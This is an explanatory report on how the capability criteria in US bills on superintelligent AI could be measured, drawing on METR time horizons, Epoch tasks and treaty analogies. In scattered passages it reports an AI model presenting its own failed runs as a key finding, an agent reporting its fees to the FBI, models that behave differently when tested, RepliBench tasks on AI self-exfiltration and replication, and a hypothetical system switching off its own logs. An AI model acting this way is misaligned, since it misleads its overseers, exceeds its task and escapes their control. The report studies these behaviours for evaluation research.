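The first step is to decide what property the legal words refer to. In the S. 2938 criterion about long operation, "autonomously" might mean that nobody intervenes while the system works, or that the system sets its own intermediate goals. Researchers have a similar problem with the word "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, so the word can describe both a program that only calls a software tool and one that pursues a long objective by itself. Two laboratories could therefore both report that they tested agents but have measured different things.

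Testers next choose a population of tasks, which is all the work the legal wording covers. They can run only a sample of these tasks, and a sample of software repairs reveals little about how well a system would run a warehouse. They then need a scoring rule, which turns each attempt into a number or a pass/fail result, and a threshold, which sets how well a system must perform to meet the criterion.

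The last step is to set a decision rule for drawing a conclusion from an imperfect sample. The rule should state how often the test may wrongly find that a system meets the criterion (a false alarm) and how often it may wrongly find that a system does not (a miss).

Suppose a regulation covers any system that would complete at least 80% of a certain kind of task in the long run, and testers try each system on 100 tasks picked at random. If they require 80 successes, they will miss a system whose true rate is exactly 80% about 44% of the time by chance. They will wrongly catch a system whose true rate is 70% about 2% of the time. Requiring only 70 successes cuts the misses to less than 1% but raises the false alarms to about 55%. Running more tasks reduces both errors. With only five tasks and a pass mark of four, the 70% system would pass more than half the time.

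Which error matters more depends on how the law uses the result. A false alarm under S. 5493 could expose an engineer to prosecution, while in a research programme it might waste a few weeks. If a definition has several criteria, the errors from each test also combine.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what the legal words refer to. For example, a model might answer most multiple-choice questions on a medical exam correctly and still be unable to do a doctor's job, which includes examining patients and noticing what patients leave out. The exam score would be a poor measure of whether the model can "match" a doctor. Reliability is the degree to which repeated tests, or different testers, produce the same result. If one examiner accepts a system's report and another rejects it, the test is unreliable, even if the task is well chosen.

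A test can be reliable without being valid. The medical exam might give the same score every time, which could make it look more trustworthy in court than it is.

### Two weapons rules that inspectors can check

Deminers rely heavily on metal detectors, which have trouble detecting mines made almost entirely of plastic. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, Amended Protocol II, prohibits the use of anti-personnel mines that "are not detectable". Its technical annex makes this criterion measurable by requiring that a mine give commonly available detection equipment a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single coherent mass.

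| Step | Amended Protocol II | First characteristic in S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal words | Mines that "are not detectable" | "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" |
| Property | Whether a deminer can find the mine | Unclear: absence of intervention, or choice of goals? |
| Population of tasks | Sweeps with common detectors | Not stated |
| Scoring rule | Strength of the signal | Not stated |
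| Threshold | The signal from 8 grams of iron | "Long" |
| Decision rule | Not stated, but a laboratory can easily repeat the measurement | Not stated |

Inspectors can check the rule because iron is the same everywhere and a laboratory can compare the mine with a reference piece. Mines of the same design are also nearly identical. A mine gives the same signal whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently.

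The rule still has gaps. A designer can build in exactly 8 grams' worth of signal, which meets the requirement even if deep burial or iron-rich soil makes the mine hard to find. For mines produced before 1997, the annex lets armies attach the metal afterwards, in a manner "not easily removable", but a determined soldier might still be able to remove it. The requirement also doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines.

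The same annex has a harder requirement for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. The annex sets exact thresholds but gives no rule for deciding from test results whether the mines meet them. To be 95% confident of meeting the 10% limit, testers would need 29 mines in a row to destroy themselves within 30 days. For the limit of one in 1,000, they would need 2,995 mines with none still working after 120 days. Setting a very low failure rate in law therefore makes a very large test necessary, even if the text doesn't mention one.

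The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) deals with bombs, shells and rockets that release smaller explosive submunitions. It exempts a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
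- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check most of these conditions by counting, weighing and opening up a sample. The condition about a single target object is harder to check because it concerns design intent, and an inspector would probably need design documents as well as trials. Requiring all five conditions to be met favours the ban, unlike the cumulative requirement in S. 2938, because the conditions define an exemption and a weapon that fails any one of them stays prohibited.

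A manufacturer can stay within the exemption with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms each. The treaty's main definition covers only submunitions lighter than 20 kilograms, so a manufacturer can also avoid it by using heavier ones. The exemption also requires the weapon to be "equipped with" a self-destruction mechanism, but the treaty doesn't specify how often the mechanism has to work.

A submunition's failure rate is a more direct measure of the harm to civilians that the treaty was meant to prevent than the number of submunitions in a shell, but the rate in tests can differ from the rate in use. For the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct fuze, the failure rate in tests was around 1%. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) estimated that about a tenth of those fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed to explode. The number of submunitions in a shell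 is the same wherever the shell is fired.

### Where AI tests break the chain

Most AI evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Around half aimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them, so they were flawed before anyone wrote a task. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. Some benchmarks also measured two things at once. For example, a model that solves a logic puzzle but puts the answer in the wrong format may get a low score for reasoning.

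The same problems were still common in late 2026, although a government institute designing a test for a statute might do better than the published academic benchmarks the review covered. The research group Epoch AI has begun grading benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results for eight of them in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because their developers had not published enough information.

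SWE-bench Verified shows that even a carefully checked benchmark can fail. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model must write a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after professional developers had screened the problems, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value and stopped reporting scores on it.

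OpenAI had found two faults that pushed scores in opposite directions. Models had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training, so they could produce fixes from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If a law had used the benchmark as its test, the first fault would have caused false alarms and the second would have caused misses. The faults don't cancel out, because their sizes vary from model to model. A statute that named SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have needed amending within a year.

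One response is to combine many benchmarks, so that a flaw in any one matters less. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this to give each model a single score, but the score can change even when the model doesn't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, whereas Mantell and Stewart put it at 166. Epoch estimates the index from many results, so new data can shift a score, which may explain the difference. Two points hardly matter to a researcher, but they would decide whether a law with a threshold of 165 covered the model.

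A single score also doesn't show what a system is good at. In Lee's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower on software engineering.

Epoch also tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders check the output against a list of requirements for each task, holding it to the standard they expect of an employee. The score is the share of requirements met. In October 2026 the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

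Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A regulator relying on the index would have treated the two as equals. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

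Epoch's tasks are few (11 in the October round) and come from a single research organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold for other work. The order can even reverse on other tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra was substantially ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a benchmark from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its 206 tasks come from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but a court deciding whether a system matches people at "most" work could not adopt the benchmark as it stands.

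The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of tasks. The best model in November seems to have been about four-fifths of the way to replacing an employee if the score counts requirements met, but every model scored zero if it counts tasks done to the employee standard. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as progress towards automation, since models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models it was studying too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

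The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark with a stricter rule. Human judges compare an AI system's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's, and the system passes only if its work is at least as good. The best system passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later passed 15.8%. Partly finished work gets no credit. This probably suits a criterion about matching people better than scoring the share of requirements met, but it could give no warning that a system is one small improvement away from passing hundreds of projects.

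Even "human performance" needs a more exact threshold. In the November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not at the level Epoch expects of its employees. Both are human standards, and S. 2938 does not specify which one applies.

Epoch also changes its tasks as models improve. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for comparing new models but lowers their average score. A regulator measuring how much human work a system could do would have to keep the easy tasks.

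### One attempt to supply the numbers

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to specify every step from definitions to a verdict. The scale runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to "Full AGI" at level 4, with superintelligence above that. A system is scored between 0 and 1 on each of ten properties and must meet a set of minimum scores, or gates, to reach a level. Three of the properties roughly correspond to the three characteristics in S. 2938.

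| Property | What testers count | Level 2, "Self-Improving AI" | Level 3, "Baby AGI" | Level 4, "Full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without interruption | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families done well enough | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Self-revision | Improvement from the system's own changes | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The proposal has several strengths. Testers must publish the random settings they used, keep the rules for counting costs fixed, and report how uncertain each score is. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean of the ten scores, so a system that scores zero on one property scores zero overall. However, Chojecki introduces the gates as "defaults" that particular fields may tighten, and the experiments that illustrate the scale are synthetic, so they cannot show that real systems on either side of a gate differ in any way that should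 matter in law.

**Autonomy.** For each task, testers divide the number of uninterrupted actions by a cap, count any result above 1 as 1, and average the results. With a cap of 100, a system that solves every task in 40 actions gets a raw score of 0.4, while one that takes 100 actions per task without solving any gets 1. Chojecki advises testers to report separately how many tasks the system completed without help, and other gates depend on quality. But this score alone cannot establish that a system works "effectively", and the method includes no justification for using 0.75 to separate one level from the next. Testers also choose the cap for each field, so 0.75 could represent an hour's work in one field and a week's in another.

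**Generality.** This gate is easier to justify because it can be based on human performance. The written description of level 4 requires a system to equal human professionals across all families of tasks, which is close to the ordinary meaning of matching human ability. But the threshold in the table is only 0.90, so a system that fell short in one family out of ten could pass by the table and fail by the description. The level 3 gate of 0.5 resembles the "most" in S. 2938, though Chojecki does not give that as the reason for it. A family may also contain as few as five tasks, so luck can easily decide whether a system passes.

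**Self-revision.** The level 2 gate follows from the wording of the criterion, since any score above zero is some improvement, provided that testers can rule out chance. The higher gates are more arbitrary. In Chojecki's example, a system adds a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so testers credit the new index with 0.04. They multiply this by 0.9, because the system did nearly all the work without people, and get 0.036. They then divide by a scaling number they choose. Dividing by 0.10 gives 0.36, just below the gate for level 3, while dividing by 0.05 gives 0.72, above the gate for level 4.

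The self-revision score also leaves out the part of the S. 2938 criterion about escaping human control. A system that switched off its own activity logs but did not get better at its tasks would score zero.

All three scores are then rescaled against a lower and an upper reference point. The suggested lower point is a well-tuned AI system, and the upper one is a team of experts. Suppose a system does well enough in 80% of task families, the expert team in all of them, and the reference AI system in 40%. The tested system has covered two-thirds of the distance between the two reference points, so it scores 0.67 and passes the level 3 gate for generality. If testers later switch to a reference system that manages 70%, the same system scores 0.33 and fails. Chojecki would keep the reference points fixed for each period of comparison, which is enough for ranking systems. A statute would have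 to fix them for as long as it was in force, or a system could stop meeting the definition because its competitors had improved.

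## Can sustained autonomous operation be measured?

The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 requires a superintelligent system to work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments". Researchers can already measure something close to long autonomous work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. In November 2026 the figure for leading models was about a working week, mostly on software tasks. Tests in open-ended environments are fewer and cruder. "Long" could also refer to several different quantities, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

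### Four meanings of "long stretches of time"

**Elapsed time** is the time between starting a system and stopping it. It is easy to record but is a poor measure of ability, since a thermostat runs for years. It also depends on hardware. An agent moved to chips that are twice as fast would finish the same job in half the time and seem less capable of sustained work.

**Human working time replaced** is how long a skilled person would need to do the same job. METR uses this quantity, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against confusing it with how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system that can do a week of human work may run for only an afternoon.

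**Steps without intervention** are the commands, searches and other actions a system takes before a person steps in. Chojecki's autonomy score counts these steps, so a system that writes a program in one go scores lower than one that writes and corrects it piece by piece.

Lassiter and Bent use **temporal coherence** to mean how long a system keeps working on the right objective with an accurate memory of what it has done. They treat it as separate from autonomy, which they define as the capacity to operate without external guidance. A system that has forgotten its assignment can keep running unsupervised for days. One measure they list is the loop rate, the share of actions that repeat earlier ones. A high rate may mean that an agent is stuck, but it can also come from routine work, such as checking a shop's stock every morning.

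The table applies the four quantities to two invented cases.

| Quantity | Script that checks a price every hour for a year | Agent that rewrites a large program |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8,760 hours | 3 hours |
| Human working time replaced | 1 minute, 8,760 times over | 40 hours |
| Steps without intervention | At least 8,760 | 600 |
| Time until it loses the thread | Hardly applies: each check is independent | More than 3 hours |

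OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is a real example of the same gap. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found a solution in 88 hours, or less than four days. If every agent worked throughout, they put in about 880,000 agent-hours, which is about a century. Nobody can say how long the job would take people, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without publishing a solution.

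The 880,000 hours would not count as the length of a task under METR's method either. METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The relevant length is that of the longest piece of work that nobody can usefully split up, and the totals for the Navier–Stokes run don't show it. A statute would also have to specify whether it covers one agent or the whole team.

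### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, starting with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as finding the shell script among four files. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

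METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones. For example, successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

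Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, using the same tools the people had. The researchers recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at a level representing human performance.

The last step fits a curve to the results. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The method assumes that the log-odds fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles:

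log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the fall in the log-odds of success each time t doubles. The system's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which means a 50% chance of success. The researchers choose the values of h and β that best match the system's record. They give less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

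The confidence interval shows how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks and attempts. It is the middle 95% of the horizons calculated from 10,000 new samples, each drawn from the original data with repeats allowed. This procedure treats the human timings as exact.

In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in that growth rate than in any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard AI finds them, and a sample that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon but changes the growth rate little. This is reassuring for forecasters, but a legal threshold depends on a single system's horizon, which is less certain.

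### What the 2026 estimates can support

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Under a law with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have newly met the definition without any change to the model. Most of these changes came from the new mix of tasks and from chance. Each GPT-5 figure is within the other's confidence interval, so the method was working as intended, but a court would still need to know which version of the test applied.

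The results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. On the same older tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's previous testing software and 164 minutes with its replacement. In March, METR corrected a mistake in a statistical setting that restrains the fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Statistical choices like this matter more as models solve more of the tasks.

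Human timings are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the timings widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 20-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

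Equal ratios between horizons also don't always represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current models are far beyond that range, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with length among tasks longer than those in the set. A threshold set in another range where difficulty barely changes would separate systems that hardly differ.

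The most serious problem in 2026 was a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. There were so few tasks it couldn't do that the data barely showed where its success rate dropped, and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

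In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page had no estimate for several other new models, including GPT-5.5. METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it doesn't promise to cover every release. A regulator would need to test every system the statute covers, including those that companies use only internally.

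METR published revised results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

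This evidence is enough to conclude that leading systems can complete many software tasks that would take a professional a full day. A finding that a particular system was just above or below 40 hours would be much harder to defend, because testers would have to either pay several professionals to spend a week each on the same task and time them, or rely on estimates that a company could dispute.

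### How much reliability does "effectively" require?

Statisticians find a 50% success threshold convenient because the data are most informative there. A law could reasonably require a higher threshold, since few employers would call a worker effective who failed half of their assignments. The choice of threshold has a very large effect on the result.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than 20 hours, or about 4 hours. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

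| Required success rate | Log-odds | Doublings below 20 hours | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 20 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 4 hours |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.9 | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 6 minutes |

The same system can therefore be described as working alone for more than two ordinary working days or for six minutes. The slope of 0.6 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and here the ratio is five. The ratio was slightly higher for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

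The choice of success rate also affects when a law would begin to cover a line of models. If horizons at all success rates double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon in the example would reach 20 hours about eight months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon would reach it more than two years after.

The 99% figure is much less certain than the 80% figure because it depends on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. The philosopher Toby Ord explored a different shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate halves with every additional 20 hours of task length. This gives an 80% horizon of 6.4 hours and a 99% horizon of 17 minutes, nearly three times the 99% figure in the table. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring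 one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate can also describe either a system that succeeds on half of its attempts at every task or one that always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest. Real systems fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard model would predict.

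Two systems that each succeed on 50% of first attempts can perform very differently when allowed to retry. If a system has an independent 50% chance on every attempt and can tell when it has succeeded, it will complete about 99.9% of tasks within ten tries. A system that always fails at the same half of the tasks will still complete only 50%. A legal test should therefore specify how many attempts a system gets and report results for each task as well as the average.

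### Evidence from open-ended environments

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear automatic scoring. In an open-ended environment, by contrast, objectives may be vague, conditions can change during the work, and nobody may know for weeks whether a decision was right.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changed or resources were limited. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The systems had particular trouble when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information on their own. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 abandoned the task early in 16 of the 32 failed attempts that were reviewed, either by submitting a nonsensical answer or by not checking its work.

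Human working time also becomes ambiguous in realistic settings. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. AI models failed it in all 30 attempts. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a newcomer eight hours, which an experienced employee might do in an hour or two.

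Automatic scoring can also overstate how much finished work a system produces. In August 2025 METR compared two ways of scoring the same programming work on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of cases. When reviewers judged each contribution as a whole, they found none ready to use without changes, because of gaps in testing, documentation or code quality. The sample was small and newer models are much better at programming, but the comparison shows that "effectively" could mean producing code that works or producing work that an employer would accept.

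*Vending-Bench* (2025), by the testing company Andon Labs, more directly measures coherence over a long period. An AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business, finding suppliers by email, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. None of these steps is difficult, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep doing them sensibly over hundreds or thousands of actions. The score is the value of the business at the end.

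Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first round, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. It lost money in its worst run. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after it misread a delivery date and tried to sell stock that hadn't arrived. In one run, the agent decided to close the business and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Few agents recovered after losing track. The failures didn't coincide with when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not prevent them.

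Models have improved since then. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a full year, the leading models of late 2025 started with the same $500 and finished with several thousand dollars. The benchmark is useful for a legal criterion because it can show when an agent goes off course and whether it recovers. But it covers only one small environment, a simulated shop with simulated customers, and a developer could train a model specifically to run it.

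*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers one feared kind of long autonomous operation, in which an AI system copies itself and survives without human help. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test four abilities the system would need: obtaining resources, getting hold of its own weights, installing itself on other computers, and staying there for long periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the families when a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, and on 9 when testers used only the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

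Testing the parts separately is safer and cheaper than letting a system try to spread. Failure at an essential part is good evidence that the system would fail overall, but passing every part is weaker evidence that it would succeed. A system with an independent 90% chance of completing each step of a 20-step plan would finish the plan only about 12% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

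METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the same update, METR credited leading models with a working week on tasks that are easier to check. Judged on software tasks alone, these systems plainly work for "long stretches", but there is much less evidence that they do so "in open-ended environments".

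### How long do people leave agents alone?

Companies also hold records of what their agents do for customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. A turn lasts until the agent stops or a person interrupts it, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

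These are elapsed times, far shorter than the 320-minute horizon that METR estimated in January for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in use at the time. The figures don't conflict, because agents work faster than people and most users ask for small jobs. Turn length rose fairly smoothly across model releases, which suggests that much of the growth came from users' increasing trust and from changes to the product.

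Usage records can prove that a system has worked alone for a certain time, but short turns don't show that it couldn't work for longer. The criterion in S. 2938 is what the AI "can enable", so the records could help show that a system meets it but would rarely show that it doesn't. Some researchers grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer, but this reflects how much the user oversees the system more than how long the system can work alone.

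### What a defensible test would state

A test for this criterion would need to settle each of the points that the bill leaves open. One version might read as follows:

- **Quantity:** the human working time of a single task that people could not usefully divide among themselves.
- **Tasks:** a random sample from several named kinds of work. An independent body keeps the tasks secret, and experts judge the results of those that have no automatic check.
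- **People:** professionals with five years' experience and a week to get to know the project. The report includes their failed attempts.
- **System:** a named model with named tools, a fixed budget and one attempt per task, set up by testers who have tried to get the best out of it.
- **Intervention:** none after the opening instructions. Any hint or correction counts as a failure.
- **Threshold:** at least 80% success on tasks of 40 hours.

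The required success rate largely determines how much testing is needed. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 80% of the time, testers would need it to complete 14 randomly chosen tasks in a row, or a larger number with a few failures. Timing three people on each of those 14 tasks would take 1,680 hours, which is less than METR spent on its original set. For a 99% success rate, the system would need to complete 299 tasks in a row, and the human timings would take nearly 36,000 hours. A statute that required very high reliability on long tasks would therefore be impractical to test.

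Open-endedness needs a separate test, because tasks with fixed endings can't show whether a system stays on course when there is no ending. A long simulation like *Vending-Bench* could test this in several kinds of business or organisation, including some new to the system. The rule would specify how long each run lasts, what counts as going off course, and in how many runs the system must stay on course or recover without help.

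The test also needs a rule for results whose interval includes the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a law that set the threshold at 40 hours with 50% success, the model would have been outside the definition if the government had to show that the whole interval was above 40 hours, but inside it if the developer had to show that the whole interval was below 40 hours.

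## Can breadth across tasks be measured?

The breadth criterion in S. 2938 covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks". Researchers have built several tests that compare AI systems with people across many kinds of work, but the results differ widely. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on one test of paid work and in 2.5% of projects on another. Breadth can be measured, but only after someone makes several choices that the bill leaves open.

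### Four choices behind one phrase

To measure breadth, a tester needs a list of domains, a human baseline, a rule for combining the scores, and the share of domains that counts as "most". Suppose a system scores 110% in eight of ten domains and 20% in the other two, where 100% is the median adult's score.

| Rule | Result | Does it match the median adult? |
|---|---|---|
| Count, with "most" meaning more than half | 8 of 10 domains | Yes |
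| Count, with "most" meaning at least nine in ten | 8 of 10 domains | No |
| Average | 92% | No |
| Average, with each domain capped at 100% | 84% | No |
| Geometric mean | 78% | No |
| Weakest domain | 20% | No |

A court would probably prefer a count, since "across most domains" suggests a domain-by-domain comparison. But a count treats a score of 20% the same as a score of 99%, so it can't distinguish a near miss from an almost complete lack of ability.

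How testers divide tasks into domains can change the result even when the system stays the same. If they merge the two weak domains into one, the average over nine domains rises to exactly 100%, and the system matches the median adult. If they instead split each weak domain into four, the system is strong in only eight of sixteen domains, which is not "most".

The choice of whom to compare the system with matters just as much. If a trained professional scores 125% in every domain, the system matches professionals in none of them and reaches only 88% of their level in its best domains. Comparing it with the best expert in each field would set a standard no single person could meet, because nobody is both a leading chemist and a leading translator of poetry.

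### Three published schemes

Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023. They separated performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Most of their performance levels are percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A legislator could use these levels to specify the human standard a system is compared with. For example, "exceeds human cognitive ability", the reported test in S. 5493, might mean anything from just above Competent to Superhuman. But the scheme has no fixed list of tasks and no figure for how many a system must master, so it would fill only one of the gaps in S. 2938.

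*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI system to "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in both the range of mental abilities and the level of skill in each, which is close to the bill's wording. It uses ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The domains are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, reasoning about new problems, visual processing, auditory processing, and three kinds of memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI.

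According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the list leaves out six physical or sensory domains that are in a standard version of the theory. That version includes smell, touch and bodily coordination. The omission suits a bill about "cognitive" performance, but a law about robots might need to include some of those domains.

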